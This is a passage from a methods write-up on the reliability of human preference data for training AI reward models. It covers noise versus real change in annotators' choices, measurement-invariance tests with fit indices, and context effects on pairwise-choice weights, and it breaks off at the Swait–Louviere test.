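The same group then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 1,410 people for five sessions and analysed the 404 who passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients who differed on up to eight characteristics, such as years of life gained and number of children. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven characteristics favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

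These percentages measure how often someone gives their less common answer, while the noise-floor calculation uses flip rates, which measure how often a person's answers on two occasions differ. Someone who gives their less common answer 20% of the time will disagree with themselves on 32% of pairs of occasions, since either answer can come first (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A flip rate of 10% corresponds to giving the less common answer only about 5% of the time, so the invented company's customers are fairly consistent compared with people choosing between kidney patients.

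Keswani and colleagues also found that people changed their answers more often on comparisons that were difficult for them. Noise alone would produce this pattern, so it doesn't establish their claim that the changes are more than random noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person with fixed preferences who answers the same comparison twice gives different answers 9% of the time when the two options' scores differ by 3, and 47% of the time when they differ by 0.5.

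Better evidence of real change comes from models the researchers fitted to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed (a rank correlation of −0.12). Noise alone would make models fitted to sixty choices differ somewhat, but there is no obvious reason for it to make them differ more as the days pass. The correlation is small, though. The correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift" in the least stable group is much larger but less informative, because the researchers defined model shift as a running total that can only rise.

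Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer characteristics in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have been tired and taken shortcuts. A developer would want to learn from the later choices in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that people should also explain their reasons.

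The instability also affects prediction. Models trained on a participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. For a language model trained on all participants' choices, the difference was 5 points.

### Stable principles and unstable choices

A longer follow-up seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited back participants from the original PRISM study after about 22 months, and 530 took part. In 2023, each had described in their own words how an AI system should behave. When they saw this description again in September 2025, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Their experience of AI had changed considerably by then, as the share using it daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

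This result is compatible with frequent changes in the kidney experiments because a general description does not settle most particular choices. A person can want honest and considerate answers for two years and still hesitate between a blunt answer and a gentle one. When someone values two options almost equally, a little noise can reverse the choice without any change in the underlying values.

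How the question is asked also matters. The kidney experiments disguised their repeated questions, whereas PRISM-X participants read their own words and said whether they still agreed, which makes it easy to say yes. Asking for a new description before showing the old one would have been a harder test. Nearly half (46.8%) edited their text, though mostly in small ways, so 92% is probably an upper estimate of how many would have written much the same thing again.

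In PRISM-X, participants talked to four chatbots at once, then rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the four. Their highest rating and first-place ranking went to the same chatbot 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Nobody ranked the same conversations twice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 31% came from the change from ratings to rankings and how much was noise. People might have disagreed with their own rankings nearly as often if they had ranked the conversations again.

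### Sorting inconsistent answers by cause

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to go beyond counting changed answers and identify what lay behind them. Their four types of response differ in how much they reveal about what a person wants:

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Very different ratings of the same item, especially one that gives little reason to prefer anything | Exclude it or give it less weight |
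| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | Different ratings for equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale | Ratings that make no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the instrument or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may not be fully settled | Similar answers over time and across wordings | Train on it, allowing for disagreement between people |

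The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues use "artifact" more narrowly than the general definition, which would also count an effect of wording on answers.

They used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM and PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points on scales of roughly 100 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

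They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired ratings. If those differences were normally distributed noise around zero, about 32% would exceed one standard deviation, so noise alone could explain a rate near a third. A stricter cut-off of two standard deviations is more informative. In a wider set of 3,000 PluriHarms pairs, 14.7% of differences exceeded it, compared with about 5% under a normal distribution. Large differences are therefore more common than simple noise would suggest, although some prompts in that set were less alike.

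The PRISM figures are harder to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, far above the overall 19.9%. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. Pairing the different chatbots' answers to each opening message would give a similar number of pairs, at most about 48,000. If the count includes those pairs, the inconsistency is largely people rating different answers differently, as the task asked them to.

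#### The 44 repeated cases

For a stricter test, the researchers kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the message, the answer and the chatbot were all identical. This left 44 cases, in which the ratings differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive.

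All 44 cases had already passed the 15-point filter. We can't calculate how often repetition changed a rating without knowing how many identical answers people rated consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show how common each type is among consistent answers.

Some of the cases may not be repeats over time. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same chatbot side by side, and for a simple greeting the two could well be identical. Kirk and colleagues note a spike of PRISM scores at exactly 50, which the slider records if nobody moves it. Four of the nine cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a 50. A person who saw the same answer twice might have rated one copy and left the other's slider untouched. This can't fully explain the greeting with three scores, which must have come from more than one screen, but it would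 mean that the interface produced some of the supposed non-attitudes.

The researchers classified each case by their own judgment, considering the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether several standards of judgment could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They report that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, and take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. This result was almost guaranteed, because they classified a case as a non-attitude largely when its content seemed to offer no basis for a preference. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look the same as a very unstable constructed preference.

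#### Different wordings in PluriHarms

The evidence from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has a related weakness. The researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They then selected 150 prompts, with at most two from the same set, and 100 people rated each prompt once. Two similar prompts may therefore be versions of the same starting prompt with different levels of harm.

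This could apply to the reactor prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues treated as equivalent. The prompts' average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, so people on the whole saw a difference between them. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software are a better example of equivalent wording, with averages of 48.2 and 49.3. Even so, 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Since nobody rated the same prompt twice, it is unclear how many people would have rated identical prompts that far apart.

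#### The effect of filtering annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They use "inconsistent" in a different sense here. An annotator counted as inconsistent on a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, if the variance of their ratings on that theme was high relative to the variance in random selections of their own ratings. But someone who gives 20 to a mild question about firearms and 90 to a request for smuggling instructions has a good reason for the spread, and PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts.

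The half of annotators who were more consistent by this measure gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper describes filtering as shifting the mean by that amount, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only half the gap, or 6.6 points.

To count changed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. According to their appendix, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total of 28, or 18.7%, may be the source of the headline figure, but a developer who filters out inconsistent annotators would see only the 17 changes.

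Even with 17 annotators, a study needs to estimate how often majority verdicts change by chance. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of their prompts to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in the panel can change the majority. Repeatedly dropping a random half of the annotators would show how many verdicts change just because of who is on the panel.

#### Objections and replies

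One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that a better statistical model of noise could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that an answer with no preference behind it is not a noisy report of one, and that inconsistent annotators lean towards milder judgments, so the errors don't cancel out. The first reply is sound in principle, but acting on it requires a reliable way to tell answers with no preference behind them from noisy reports of real preferences. The second depends on the doubtful variance measure.

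They argue, rightly, that systematic errors may not average out in large datasets. If a layout pushes everyone towards the shorter answer, collecting more choices only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks, and that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues excluded the eight people who failed any of three checks. But the median participant took 65 minutes, and three checks can't guarantee attention to all 150 prompts. Inattention may also vary with content, since people may find some kinds more boring than others.

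Ghafouri and colleagues expect human preferences to remain important for safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even if developers rely more on tasks that can be checked automatically. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across datasets, or whether filtering by their measures would improve a reward model.

They also acknowledge that consistency checks miss differences between annotators who each interpret a word such as "helpful" consistently but not in the same way as one another. Finding these differences requires either several items per latent variable, with an analysis of how each item works for different people, or interviews about what people thought the question meant.

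### What public datasets lack

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because most preference datasets are even less suitable. The same person rarely judges the same answer twice, and the data often lack equivalent wordings and records of when each judgment took place. None of the four datasets below combines all the features that a comparison of contexts needs:

| Dataset | Same items for everyone | Planned repeats in one context | Same items in two contexts |
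|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | No, people wrote their own messages | No | No, the survey asked about general priorities |
| PluriHarms | Yes, 150 prompts | No | No |
| PRISM-X | No, people wrote their own messages | No | Yes, ratings and rankings |
| Kidney choices (Keswani and colleagues) | Yes, for six comparisons | Yes | Sessions only, with the same way of asking |

Repeating items is the cheapest feature to add. For a project with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that also testing equivalent wordings would cost 15% to 25% of the budget, and that a full validation, with interviews and a second round one or two weeks later, would cost 50% or more.

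Twenty repeats per person are useful for estimating the average noise across many people, but not for judging individuals. If everyone had a true flip rate of 10%, about one person in eight would show no flips in 20 repeats, and about one in eight would show four or more. An analyst might conclude that the first group was careful and the second careless, even though they differed only by luck.

The company with two interfaces could have 100 people each judge ten pairs twice on the wide screen and twice in the narrow window. The 4,000 answers would cost $2,000 at the same price. They would provide 1,000 repeated choices within each interface, as well as the comparison between them.

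## Testing ratings for configural, metric and scalar invariance

The standard way to test ratings for invariance is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which Karl Jöreskog proposed in 1971. The analyst specifies which items measure which latent variable and fits that model to the ratings from all contexts at once. The analyst then makes the loadings equal across contexts, and then the intercepts as well. If the fit gets much worse after either step, the parameters made equal in that step probably differ across contexts.

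Suppose people rate three chatbot answers from 1 to 7, one about medicine, one about wiring a lamp and one about investing. Each answer contains a safety warning, and the latent variable is how much people value caution. On the wide screen, every item has an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8, and the average latent value is zero. In the narrow window, the average latent value is 0.25 higher. The narrow layout also makes the investing answer's warning more prominent, which raises that item's intercept by 0.6.

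| Answer | Average, wide screen | Average, narrow window | Rise due to preference | Rise due to layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wiring | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Investing | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| All three | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average rating rises by 0.4 points, of which 0.2 is a real difference and 0.2 is an artifact. An analyst who looked only at the bottom row would report twice the real difference.

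### Choosing the unit

The analyst first decides what each row of the data represents. If the latent variable is a property of people, each row is a person and the columns are that person's ratings of the same few responses. If it is a property of responses, each row is a response and the columns are ratings of its attributes, such as clarity and accuracy. Many preference datasets instead have one row for each time someone rated a response. These ratings depend on both the rater and the response, so a factor model fitted to them may mix differences between people with differences between responses. In the example, each row is a person, and each context has a different group of 200 people.

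The latent variable also needs a scale. Analysts often set its average to zero and its variance to one in the first context, so one unit is one standard deviation of how much people there value caution. They then use the items to apply this scale to the second context, which only works if the items function the same way there.

A single overall rating per person is not enough to test invariance. In each context it provides only two numbers, an average and a variance, but the model has five parameters: an intercept, a loading, an error variance, and the latent variable's average and variance.

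### Structure, loadings and intercepts

The analyst first fits the configural model, in which the same items measure the same latent variable in both contexts but the loadings and intercepts are free to differ. There is no earlier model to compare it with, so the analyst checks whether it reproduces the averages, variances and covariances of the ratings in each context. Leitgöb and colleagues also recommend checking that the standardised loadings, which here are the correlations between each item and the latent variable, exceed about 0.3 to 0.4. Passing this step justifies going on to the next one, but they stress that it doesn't yet allow any meaningful comparison between contexts.

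With only three items, as in the example, this step can't fail. A fourth item would make failure possible, because the model would have only eight parameters (four loadings and four error variances) to match ten variances and covariances.

The configural model fails when the items group differently in the two contexts. For example, the ratings might reflect only caution on the wide screen, but both caution and impatience with long answers in the narrow window. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gave human personality questionnaires to language models and found that no standard model of human personality fitted the answers acceptably. The study did not go on to compare groups of language models, because adding constraints could only worsen the fit.

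Something similar may happen with expert feedback. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI responses about mental health on several qualities. One rater gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of 360 responses, while another spread the ratings over 3, 4 and 5. The first rater's scores are lower, and because they hardly vary, they carry little information about how this item relates to the others. The ratings for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the raters barely distinguished between the two, so there would be little basis for modelling them as separate latent variables.

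The metric model then holds each item's loading equal across contexts, and the analyst compares its fit with the configural model's. If the fit is not meaningfully worse, the analyst can compare how the latent variable relates to other things, such as whether valuing caution rises with age equally fast in both contexts, but can't yet compare averages. Metric invariance would fail if, for example, the narrow window hid part of the investing answer and that item's loading dropped from 0.8 to 0.4. Someone two units more cautious than average would rate the answer 1.6 points higher than average on the wide screen, but only 0.8 points higher in the narrow window.

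The scalar model also holds the intercepts equal, and it is compared with the metric model. Passing this step permits comparisons of latent averages. The example fails because a single change in how much people value caution must now explain the rises of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The best compromise raises the latent average by about 0.5, which predicts a rise of roughly 0.4 for every item, too much for two items and far too little for the third. The estimated 0.5 is also double the true change of 0.25, so an analyst who ignored the poor fit would make the same error as one who compared the raw averages.

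Letting the investing item keep a separate intercept, an approach called partial invariance, brings the estimate back to 0.25. But the same averages are consistent with a rise of 1.0 in how much people value caution and a drop of 0.6 in the intercepts of the other two items. The first explanation involves one intercept change and the second involves two, but they fit the data equally well. The test also wouldn't detect a layout that raised all three intercepts equally.

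### Measuring the fit

Chi-square is the gap between the ratings and the model's predictions, multiplied by the sample size. A model's degrees of freedom are the number of observed averages, variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters. If an added constraint is true, chi-square should rise by about as much as the degrees of freedom do. In the example, each step adds two degrees of freedom, so a rise in chi-square of more than 5.99 is significant at the 5% level.

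The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better the model is than a baseline in which the items are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ² of baseline − df of baseline)

A value of 1 is the best possible. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses misfit per degree of freedom, and for G contexts with N people in total it is

RMSEA = √( G × (χ² − df) / (df × N) )

Negative values of χ² − df count as zero. *Scale length does matter* gives the usual interpretation of this index, in which values up to 0.05 are good and values from 0.05 to 0.08 are fair.

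If each rating has a standard deviation of 1, the example with 200 people per context gives roughly these results:

| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| Metric | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Scalar | 64 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The baseline model has a chi-square of about 494 with 6 degrees of freedom, so the scalar model's CFI is 1 − 60/488, or about 0.88. All three measures indicate that the intercepts differ.

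Smaller artifacts are harder to judge. Suppose the layout raises the investing item's intercept by 0.1 instead of 0.6, which changes the average rating by only 0.03 points. With 200 people per context, chi-square typically rises by about 4, which isn't significant. With 5,000 per context, it rises by about 47, which is highly significant even though the difference is trivial. Researchers turned to other indices mainly because of this sensitivity to sample size. In the large sample, CFI falls by just 0.004, but RMSEA rises from zero to about 0.05.

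*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) reports a sequence of chi-square tests on a questionnaire that measures how threatening people find AI in three applications, including loan decisions. Holding the loadings equal raised chi-square by 26.2 for 16 degrees of freedom (p = 0.052), which narrowly passed. Holding the intercepts equal raised it by a further 32.6 for another 16 (p = 0.008), which failed. The researchers suspected that the loan questions caused the failure and continued with a model that held only some of the intercepts equal.

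*Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* (Perazzo, Granville‐Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compares how Brazilian five-year-olds at school and at a dental clinic answered seven questions about whether their teeth make it hard to eat, sleep or smile. Equal loadings fitted well in both settings, but the scalar constraints lowered CFI from 0.999 to 0.986 and raised RMSEA from 0.015 to 0.062. Perazzo and colleagues think a child may see the questions differently as a dental patient. However, the two samples came from separate studies in different cities, and 59% of the clinic children had had toothache, compared with 24% of the school children. The test shows that the questions work differently in the two samples, but random assignment would be needed to show that the setting is the reason.

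### The usual cut-offs and their limits

The most common rule is to accept a constraint if CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. The CFI limit dates from 2002, when Cheung and Rensvold simulated data from two groups and examined how 20 fit indices changed under the constraints. Chen ran two further simulation studies for *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007). *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), a study of online pieceworkers, gives Chen's rule for samples above 300 as a fall of 0.010 in CFI supplemented by a rise of 0.015 in RMSEA.

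Other researchers have proposed different limits. Jorgensen, Kite and colleagues (2018), in *Permutation Randomization Methods for Testing Measurement Equivalence and Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, note that Cheung and Rensvold chose their limits only to control false alarms, and that a later team recommended 0.002 for CFI to catch more real failures. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) is more lenient, allowing changes of up to 0.02 in CFI and 0.03 in RMSEA at the metric step when comparing many countries. A fall of 0.005 in CFI at the metric step would therefore fail under the 0.002 limit but pass under the 0.02 limit.

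The same cut-off allows different amounts of artifact in different questionnaires. In the example, CFI falls by 0.01 when the layout shifts one of the three intercepts by about 0.17 points. If the loadings were 0.5 instead of 0.8, with the same overall spread of ratings, a shift of about 0.09 would produce the same fall. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* proposes replacing the fixed limits with ones derived by simulating data from the analyst's own model and sample.

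Jorgensen and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The analyst randomly shuffles the context labels among people, refits the models, records the change in fit and repeats this many times. Shuffling removes any systematic difference between contexts, so the recorded changes show what to expect by chance with these items and this sample size. In simulations, fixed cut-offs for CFI and similar indices produced too many false positives in smaller samples, while permutation kept the rate close to the intended level.

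Permutation is especially useful at the configural step, where chi-square can reject a model either because it fits poorly overall or because the groups differ. Suppose four latent variables explain 16 items fairly well, but every item is also slightly connected to the other three latent variables, equally for men and women. With enough data, chi-square will reject the model, even though it is equally wrong for both groups. Shuffling the group labels tests only whether the groups differ. It is still a significance test, though, so very large samples will reveal differences too small to matter. It therefore helps to convert any failure into rating points, such as the 0.2 that the layout adds to the average in the example.

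Looking only at changes in fit can also hide a bad model. In *Anger and Anxiety as Sequential Predictors of Fatigue*, 3,475 people answered the same anger questions on two occasions. The configural model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.854 and an RMSEA of 0.206. The later constraints lowered CFI by only 0.001 and 0.003, so the questionnaire passed because the researchers gave changes in fit priority over absolute fit. Hayduk (2016) argues in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that researchers have long neglected to test the configural model properly. Equal loadings mean little if the model doesn't describe the answers in either context.

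RMSEA improved from 0.206 to 0.185 as the anger model became more constrained, because the index spreads the misfit over more degrees of freedom. *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models* (Beribisky and Hancock, 2023) examines an alternative that applies the RMSEA formula to the differences in chi-square and degrees of freedom between the two models. For the step that made the anger intercepts equal, this gives about 0.067, which is not usually considered a good fit.

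The choice of fit index may influence published conclusions about invariance. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, reviewed a year of psychological research and found that tests reporting indices such as CFI tended to reach higher levels of invariance. Analysts should therefore choose the index and cut-off before seeing the results.

### Ordered categories and yes/no answers

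The straight-line model treats a rating as a continuous quantity, but people can only pick whole numbers. In a more realistic model, each person has a continuous reaction to an answer, and thresholds divide the range of possible reactions into rating categories. A scale from 1 to 7 has six thresholds. The context could move them, for example by making people reluctant to give a 7. With this model, the scalar step usually holds the thresholds equal across contexts instead of the intercepts.

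Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that scalar invariance permits fewer comparisons than many researchers assume. With three or more ordered categories, it is sufficient for comparing latent averages, but comparing averages of the raw ratings requires strict invariance, which means the error variances are equal too. With yes/no answers, even comparing latent averages requires strict invariance.

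Noise can move answers across a threshold. Suppose people say yes when their reaction exceeds 1, and reactions follow a normal distribution around zero. With a standard deviation of 1, 16% say yes. If a distracting interface adds enough noise to raise the standard deviation to 1.5, 25% say yes, even though nobody's preferences have changed. An analyst who assumed equal noise in both cases would wrongly conclude that preferences had grown stronger.

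A third response category can distinguish added noise from a shift in the average reaction. If people say yes when their reaction is above 1, no when it is below −1, and "unsure" in between, the added noise raises both yes and no from 16% to 25%. A real increase in enthusiasm would raise yes and lower no. With only two categories, a single percentage can't determine both the average reaction and its spread. Models of pairwise choices have the same problem with their scale parameter.

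In one simulation, Tse and colleagues gave two groups a true difference of 0.2 in the latent average and made three of seven items noisier in one group. Comparing the raw averages of 1,000 people missed the difference (p = 0.16 for yes/no items and 0.22 for five-point items). The scalar model detected it with five-point items but missed it with yes/no items (p = 0.49). When the model also held the error variances of the other four items equal across groups, it detected the difference with both item types. Unequal noise can also make a difference appear where none exists, and Tse and colleagues report false-positive rates as high as 19.5%.

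### People who rate many answers

These calculations also assume that the rows are independent, which is false when the same people supply many of them. Suppose that 200 people each rate 20 answers and that differences between people account for a fifth of the variance in the ratings. The 4,000 ratings then estimate an average only about as precisely as 4,000/(1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 830 independent ratings would. Software that treats the ratings as coming from 4,000 separate people will exaggerate the evidence for a difference between contexts.

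Some software can correct the standard errors and chi-square for repeated raters, but the correction doesn't change what the latent variable represents. When someone rates several answers for clarity and accuracy, the two ratings may correlate because some answers are better than others. Across people, they may correlate because some raters are generous with everything. The latent variable is quality in the first case and generosity in the second. A multilevel model estimates the two patterns separately. *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies* describes the same problem for repeated questions about emotions, where the latent variables that explain someone's changing moods may not match those that explain differences between people.

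If the same people rate the same items in both contexts, the analyst can put both sets of ratings into one model. The analyst can then allow each item's errors to correlate across contexts, because someone who particularly dislikes the investing answer will probably dislike it in both.

### Comparing individuals

Scalar invariance lets a company compare the average user of one interface with the average user of another. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that it isn't enough for comparing individuals, which a company needs to do if it adjusts its chatbot to each user. Under scalar invariance, two people with the same latent value have the same expected total rating. But the company sees only the ratings, and two people with the same total may have different expected latent values.

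The difference depends on the latent averages in the two contexts and on a measure of reliability called omega, the share of the variance in total ratings that comes from the latent variable. With the wide screen's latent average set to zero, Sočan's formula becomes

difference in expected latent value (narrow − wide) = latent average in narrow window × (1 − omega in narrow window) + (omega in narrow window − omega on wide screen) × C

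where C is the person's total minus the sum of the intercepts, divided by the sum of the loadings.

Suppose the company fixes its layout so that scalar invariance holds for the three warnings, and two people, one in each context, both have a total of 15 out of 21. Omega is 0.84 in both contexts and C is 2.5. The expected latent value is about 2.1 for both people, and only 0.04 higher for the one in the narrow window. If the narrow window is noisier, so that omega there is 0.66, the expected latent value for the same total is 1.7. High ratings in a noisy context are more likely to be partly due to chance, so the best guess is closer to the average.

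Even a real difference between the contexts can make totals misleading for individuals, because the context is evidence about what a person wants. The company could use the expected latent values instead of the totals, but it would then treat two people with identical ratings differently because they used different screens.

The effect is often small. Sočan reanalysed a ten-item resilience questionnaire on which people with more education averaged about a third of a standard deviation higher and had a slightly lower omega (0.79 against 0.84). By the formula, if one person from each group has the less educated group's average score, their expected resilience differs by about 0.07 standard deviations.

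### Tests on annotators and AI users

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) is an early attempt to apply this sequence to people who label training data. Sang and Stanton used interviews and published definitions of hate speech to write 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence," and 170 annotators used the statements to judge social media content. The final model had 13 items and five latent variables, including violence, fear and groundless accusation.

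They first compared people aged 18 to 33 with older people:

| Constraint added | Rise in chi-square | Degrees of freedom | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | 8.8 | 8 | 0.36 |
| Equal intercepts | 4.4 | 8 | 0.82 |
| Equal error variances | 44.0 | 13 | 0.00003 |

Sang and Stanton concluded that the questionnaire was not invariant across age, and that older people expressed different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. But the metric and scalar steps passed, and the unequal error variances mean only that one group's answers scatter more widely around the model's predictions. That doesn't by itself show a difference in beliefs. To test for such a difference, they would have had to compare the groups' latent averages, which scalar invariance permits.

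Passing the invariance tests is weak evidence of invariance, because only 27 of the 170 annotators were in the older group, so the tests could easily have missed large differences in loadings or intercepts. The good overall fit (CFI of 0.991) is also less impressive than it looks, since Sang and Stanton repeatedly dropped items to improve the fit and then assessed it on the same people. The survey used only one hateful post and one neutral one, so the items may correlate largely because the two posts differ so much.

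They also split annotators at the median on each of five personality traits. Most of the failures they describe again involved error variances. The clearest exception was the violence scale, where more and less conscientious people had different intercepts (p = 0.047). With five traits, several scales and three steps for each, a few results like this would appear by chance. The violence scale also had only three items by this stage, so its configural model was bound to fit perfectly.

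*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) tested a questionnaire with five latent variables for invariance across gender, field of study and whether students were the first in their family to attend university. The questionnaire passed all the comparisons, since CFI never changed by more than 0.002 and RMSEA improved at every step. However, the configural models had CFIs of only about 0.90, which the researchers call borderline.

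Nobody appears to have published a test of all three kinds of invariance on the preference data used to train a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend factor analysis across groups of annotators but don't carry one out. PRISM might allow a partial test, because participants rated several qualities of the answers they chose. An analyst could compare those ratings between controversial and other conversations, although the people in them wrote different messages and judged different answers.

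## Testing whether pairwise choices reflect the same weights

Most reward models learn from choices between two answers instead of ratings. A choice has no intercept or loading to compare across contexts, but an analyst can compare how much weight people give to each attribute of an answer. Suppose the company scores its answers for accuracy, length and warmth, and models the choice between an answer on the left and one on the right as

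log-odds of choosing left = position constant + scale × (accuracy weight × lead in accuracy + length weight × lead in length + warmth weight × lead in warmth)

A lead is the left answer's score minus the right answer's. The model is Bradley–Terry, with each answer's score built from its attributes and a constant added for any habit of picking the left side. The scale parameter multiplies all the weights and is smaller when choices are noisier.

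The three levels of invariance have rough counterparts here:

| Level | For ratings | For pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the same latent variable | The same attributes matter |
| Metric | Equal loadings | Proportional weights |
| Scalar | Equal intercepts | No constant favours an answer for its position or format |

This is only an analogy. Unequal loadings are a fault in the measurement, because a loading describes how a questionnaire works. A change in the proportions of a choice model's weights may be the real difference the company is looking for, since those weights describe what people want. The last row also differs, because intercepts only have to match across contexts, while a position constant should be zero in both. If the constant is 0.2, people choose the left answer 55% of the time when both answers are equally good, which is an artifact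 even if it happens on both screens.

### Shifts that cancel out

Suppose the narrow window is so irritating that people like every answer one point less. Choices depend only on the gaps between scores, so the company can't detect this drop from pairwise data, however many choices it collects.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of the statistical literature, describes pairwise choices as lacking an origin, meaning that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, an analyst can't add a rater's age to the model on its own, since it is the same for both answers and cancels out. Age can enter only through an interaction with an attribute, for instance if older people give more weight to length. The interface is also the same for both answers, so it too can enter only through an interaction.

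Generous and harsh judges produce the same pairwise data, which is convenient if the company only wants to know which answer is better. To find out whether people on phones are less satisfied, it would also need ratings or an option such as "neither answer is good enough".

### Noise shrinks every weight

Choices reveal only the ratio of preference to noise. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the noise level varies between prompts, so each prompt has its own ratio. The usual solution is to set the noise scale to 1 in one context and estimate the weights. But if the analyst does this separately in each context, noisier choices produce smaller estimated weights on everything.

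The table shows one set of invented weights for the wide screen and two possible sets for the narrow window. The last column is for a choice between two answers where one is a point more accurate and the other a point longer.

| | Accuracy | Length | Warmth | Length ÷ accuracy | Choose the more accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide screen | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 65% |
| Narrow window, first possibility | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 57% |
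| Narrow window, second possibility | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 43% |

The accuracy weight halves in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. In the first, all three weights halve, as they would if the noise doubled. People still make the same trade-offs and prefer the same answer in every pair, but they choose it less reliably. In the second, length now matters more relative to accuracy, and the majority now prefers the longer answer.

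Noise can also change within a session. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, found that the unexplained variation in people's choices grew as they made more pairwise comparisons. If everyone used the narrow window second, fatigue alone could make the weights estimated from those choices smaller.

The weights could also halve because people in the narrow window care half as much about every attribute of the answers. Repeating the questions wouldn't distinguish this from doubled noise, because the rate at which people change their choices also depends only on the ratio of preference to noise. The company could instead add an attribute that it assumes people value equally in both contexts, such as seconds of waiting time. The weight on waiting would halve along with the others if noise had doubled, but would stay the same if people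 cared less about the answers themselves.

### The Swait–Louviere test

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test that separates a change in noise from a change in relative weights. It compares three models by their log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the choices people made. Log-likelihood is the negative of the total reward-model loss, so values closer to zero are better.

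Suppose the company collects 900 choices on the wide screen and 930 in the narrow window. The answers in a pair typically differ by about 0.8 points on each attribute, and there is no position effect. The analyst fits these models:

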